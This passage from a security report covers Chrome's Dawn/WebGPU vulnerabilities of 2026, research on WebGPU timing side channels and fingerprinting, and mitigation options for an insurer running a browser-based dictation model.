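Google has fixed many more Dawn flaws since. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-6310 chromium-browser* (2026) describes another use-after-free that could let an attacker who already controls the page's process escape the sandbox. Some later flaws were worse because, as described, they do not require the attacker to control that process first. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-9889* (2026) covers one on Android, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-14417 chromium-browser* (2026) and *CVE-2026-14420 chromium-browser* (2026) cover two that affected Chrome generally.

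| CVE | Published | Fixed in Chrome | Must the attacker already control the page's process? | Google's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5281 | April | 146.0.7680.177 or .178 | Yes | High |
| CVE-2026-6310 | April | 147.0.7727.101 | Yes | High |
| CVE-2026-9889 | May | 148.0.7778.216 (Android) | No | Critical |
| CVE-2026-10927 | June | 149.0.7827.53 | Yes | High |
| CVE-2026-14417 | July | 150.0.7871.46 | No | Critical |
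| CVE-2026-14420 | July | 150.0.7871.46 | No | Critical |

The five later flaws could "potentially" let an attacker escape the sandbox, according to their descriptions, which don't mention any attacks. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-10968 chromium-browser* (2026) describes a Dawn flaw that could do harm without a sandbox escape, by leaking data from other sites on Windows, again to an attacker who already controlled the page's process.

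Google's severity rating sometimes differs widely from the CVSS score. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14416* (2026) lists a Dawn flaw that Google rated low but that has a CVSS score of 9.6. The description mentions a possible sandbox escape, which would explain the score but not the low rating. Google restricts access to the details until most users have updated, so outsiders can't tell which is right. It's safer to install the update without waiting to find out.

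These flaws threaten anyone whose browser has WebGPU turned on, even if they never visit a site that runs a model, because an attacker can put the necessary code on their own page. Removing the insurer's dictation page therefore wouldn't reduce the risk. The page would add to the risk only if the insurer told claimants to turn WebGPU on or keep using an old browser, or if somebody planted an attack in one of the page's scripts.

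### How browser makers respond

Google now finds most of the flaws itself. The July edition of Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) announced 370 security fixes in Chrome 151. Google had reported all seven critical flaws, including one in Dawn. Mondoo's *CHROME 2026 06 02* (2026) lists 429 fixes for Chrome 149, the month before. The counts are this high partly because searching has improved, with some of it now done by AI. In the autumn, Google's bulletins credited discoveries to its own Big Sleep system, to OpenAI's Codex Security and to an Anthropic researcher working with Claude. So a long list of fixes is not evidence that Chrome is getting less safe.

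Searching the same code again can reveal flaws that earlier searches missed. Chromium's *GPU Command Buffer* describes new fuzzers that the project's security researchers wrote for the channel between the page's process and the GPU process. The researchers found a new high-severity flaw in functions that older fuzzers already covered.

*Google fixes Chrome zero-day with in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-5281)* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google also announced a faster Chrome release cycle from September 2026. Chrome then went from version 153 in September to 155 in October. But on 18 September, *New Chrome update fixes two critical flaws and 14 other vulnerabilities* (Cubbins, 2026) reported another critical memory flaw in Dawn.

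Other browsers built on Chromium have to adopt each fix. On 1 April, Vivaldi had already released the fix for CVE-2026-5281, while Microsoft was still working on one for Edge. Rapid7's entry for the Android flaw also lists Qt WebEngine, a component that desktop programs use to display web pages. These programs contain their own copy of the browser engine, which Chrome's updates don't patch. The insurer should look for them when it makes its inventory.

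### What a valid page can learn

Validation stops a shader from reading memory that belongs to others, but it doesn't hide how long the work takes. *What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured what this timing reveals, using a set of tests called WGPULens that ran only valid code and exploited no flaws.

The clearest result is that a web page can guess whether a device has compiled a particular shader before. The browser and the driver have to compile a shader into a "pipeline" before it can run, which takes time. They keep the compiled pipeline, so creating it again is usually faster. The page makes its guess by creating the pipeline and timing how long that takes.

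AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well such a test separates two cases. Take one shader that is new to the device and one that it has compiled before, each at random. If T is the time that each takes, then

AUROC = P(T_new > T_old) + ½ P(T_new = T_old).

A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. In Chrome on a Windows computer, the result was 0.986 with an AMD graphics processor and 0.961 with an NVIDIA one. The AMD result means that the new shader took longer in about 99 of 100 such pairs. A web page's share of correct guesses about its visitors would be a different figure, because the page has only one timing to judge, not a pair, and needs a cutoff for what counts as slow.

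In those two tests, the same page compiled the shader and timed it, so the tests show only that a page can measure the effect. The privacy problem arises when one page compiles the shader and an unrelated page times it.

| Who compiled the shader, seen from the page that timed it | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Another site | 0.948 |
| The same browser under a different user profile | 0.958 |
| The same site in another tab | 0.545 |
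| Another browser on an Apple M1 computer (average of three pairs) | 0.718 |

The first three rows come from the AMD configuration. Oddly, the signal crossed between sites but not between two tabs of one site. Santos-Grueiro points out that the tests changed several things at once, including the tab, the process and the cache, so they don't prove that the site boundary itself makes the difference. They also don't show whether the browser, the driver or the operating system keeps the compiled shader.

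A hostile site might use this to learn whether a visitor had run a particular AI model. It probably couldn't tell that they had used the insurer's page, because other sites with the same library and model would compile much the same shaders. Measuring a shader also compiles it, so the site would presumably get only one good attempt for each. Santos-Grueiro did not try any of this on real sites.

A page could also detect other programs' use of the graphics processor. On the Apple computer, a page in Chrome could distinguish whether a separate test program was using the processor or idle, with a macro-F1 of 0.946. This score penalises both missed activity and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. When Santos-Grueiro shuffled the labels to measure chance performance, the best score was 0.695. The score on the NVIDIA processor was lower, between 0.74 and 0.78.

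Less precise clocks would help against only one of these two tests. On the Apple computer, the cross-browser compilation test fell to 0.512, close to chance, when the page could measure time only by counting screen frames. The activity test, however, got its best result with that kind of rough timing.

Researchers had attacked graphics processors through WebGPU before. WebGPU-SPY used cache activity on Intel's integrated graphics processors to identify which website a person was visiting, and Giner and colleagues automated cache attacks on desktop graphics processors from several makers.

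### Recognising a device

A site can also use WebGPU for fingerprinting, which means recognising a returning device without a cookie. Santos-Grueiro asked volunteers to run a set of WebGPU tasks on a public page and combined the outputs and timings into a signature. Each of the 1,095 records gave a different signature.

The tracking risk is smaller than it sounds, because a signature has to be both unique and the same on the next visit. Of 80 browsers that returned, only 57 produced the same signature every time. Timing accounts for nearly all of the variety, since the outputs alone divided the 1,095 records into just 16 groups. Some of the differences may therefore be noise, though pure noise would be unlikely to repeat exactly in 57 browsers.

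The fixed details that WebGPU reveals, such as the processor's features and limits, were the same on every visit for all 80. But they divided the 1,095 records into only 122 groups, the largest with 168 members. Older methods, such as screen size, fonts and drawing tests, already made 1,091 of the records unique when combined, so WebGPU adds little for a site that can use all of them. It matters more in a browser that hides them. The WebGPU signature added 7.1 bits of information to what the browser and operating system alone reveal, enough to narrow about 140 possibilities down to one.

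Santos-Grueiro observed only artificial programs written for the study and did not try to steal passwords, pictures or prompts. The repeat visits don't show whether a signature survives months of browser and driver updates.

Popular sites show little sign of doing any of this yet. A crawler tried 10,000 of them and loaded 7,477. It found signs of WebGPU on 56, mostly code that checked which graphics processor was present. None of the sites compiled a shader or ran a computation while loading. In 28 cases, the WebGPU code was near other code that looked related to fingerprinting. But the crawler did not click or log in, so it would have missed a page like the insurer's, where the model might start only when the claimant presses a button.

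### Choices for a site owner

The insurer can offer a version of the dictation page that runs entirely on WebAssembly, which it needs anyway because WebGPU often isn't available. Of the 1,534 attempts that Santos-Grueiro could reconstruct from the volunteers' uploads, 407 did not finish, usually on devices where the browser did not identify a graphics processor.

Models run more slowly without graphics access. In *Characterizing WebGPU Dispatch Overhead for LLM Inference Across Four GPU Vendors*, Maczan (2026) ran a small language model outside the browser on a powerful desktop computer. It produced 21.0 tokens per second through WebGPU and 13.7 on the CPU. WebAssembly would probably be slower than 13.7 tokens per second, because it adds its own checks.

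WebGPU's speed advantage over WebAssembly is limited because it also checks every operation, and a language model needs hundreds of small operations for each token. Each operation added 24 to 71 microseconds in most of Maczan's tests, but about 1,040 in Firefox, possibly because Firefox deliberately limits the rate. Developers should therefore time both versions in each major browser before assuming WebGPU is faster. For short dictations with a small Whisper model, WebAssembly may well be fast enough.

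If the insurer used WebAssembly for everyone, its page would still work for people who had turned WebGPU off. This would not protect people who had left it on, because other sites they visited could still use WebGPU.

### Choices for an administrator

For the insurer's own staff, the most useful measure is to make sure browsers update and restart. Chrome downloads updates automatically, but a new version takes effect only after a restart, and Google releases each one gradually over "days/weeks". The administrator should check which version is running and set a deadline for an automatic restart, although this will interrupt some work. Under the insurer's rule for urgent releases, CVE-2026-5281 warranted a same-day update because an exploit already existed.

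Some companies choose Chrome's Extended Stable version, which changes less often but doesn't always receive security fixes at the same time as the normal version. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for Chrome 153, which came out in September, lists three use-after-free flaws in the payments code (CVE-2026-87474, CVE-2026-87558 and CVE-2026-87581). The same three appear among the October fixes for Extended Stable. For a claims office with ordinary web applications, the normal version is the better choice.

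The administrator can also turn WebGPU off where the browser allows it. This would stop pages from reaching flaws in Dawn that are exposed only through WebGPU. Judging by the crawl, few people would notice, though some video editors, games and pages with local models would slow down or stop working. To test the setting, the administrator can open a page that requests WebGPU and check that the request fails.

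Turning off WebGPU would not stop attackers from reaching the GPU process, because WebGL, the older graphics interface, also uses it. Four of the five critical flaws in Chrome 153 were in WebGL. It is still reasonable to turn off WebGPU on computers with especially sensitive data, or for a few days when a flaw is under attack and no fix exists. Doing so is a poor substitute for updating the browser, and graphics drivers need their own updates.

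### Choices for a browser maker

Browser makers could keep a separate cache for each site, so that one site could not learn what another has compiled. Santos-Grueiro imitated this by making small changes to the shaders' source code, so that the browser treated them as different shaders. On Windows, the AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.606, and creating a pipeline that would otherwise have been cached took about 6 milliseconds longer. On the Apple computer, the AUROC fell by 0.239 and the delay was about half a millisecond. The Windows figure comes from only two recordings, and a real change inside a browser might add more or less delay.

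A delay of 6 milliseconds is negligible for one shader, but a model may need many. Separate caches would also make every site compile its shaders on a visitor's first visit, even if another site had just compiled the same ones. The insurer's claimants would wait slightly longer the first time and notice no difference afterwards. That seems acceptable, but the caches may belong partly to the driver or the operating system, in which case the browser maker can't separate them alone.

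Separate caches would not stop a page from sensing other programs' activity, because the page and those programs share the processor itself. Less precise clocks gave mixed results, and they make animation and games less smooth. A browser could also ask the user before giving a page full access to WebGPU. But most people can't judge such a request, and a claimant who wants to dictate a report will agree to it.
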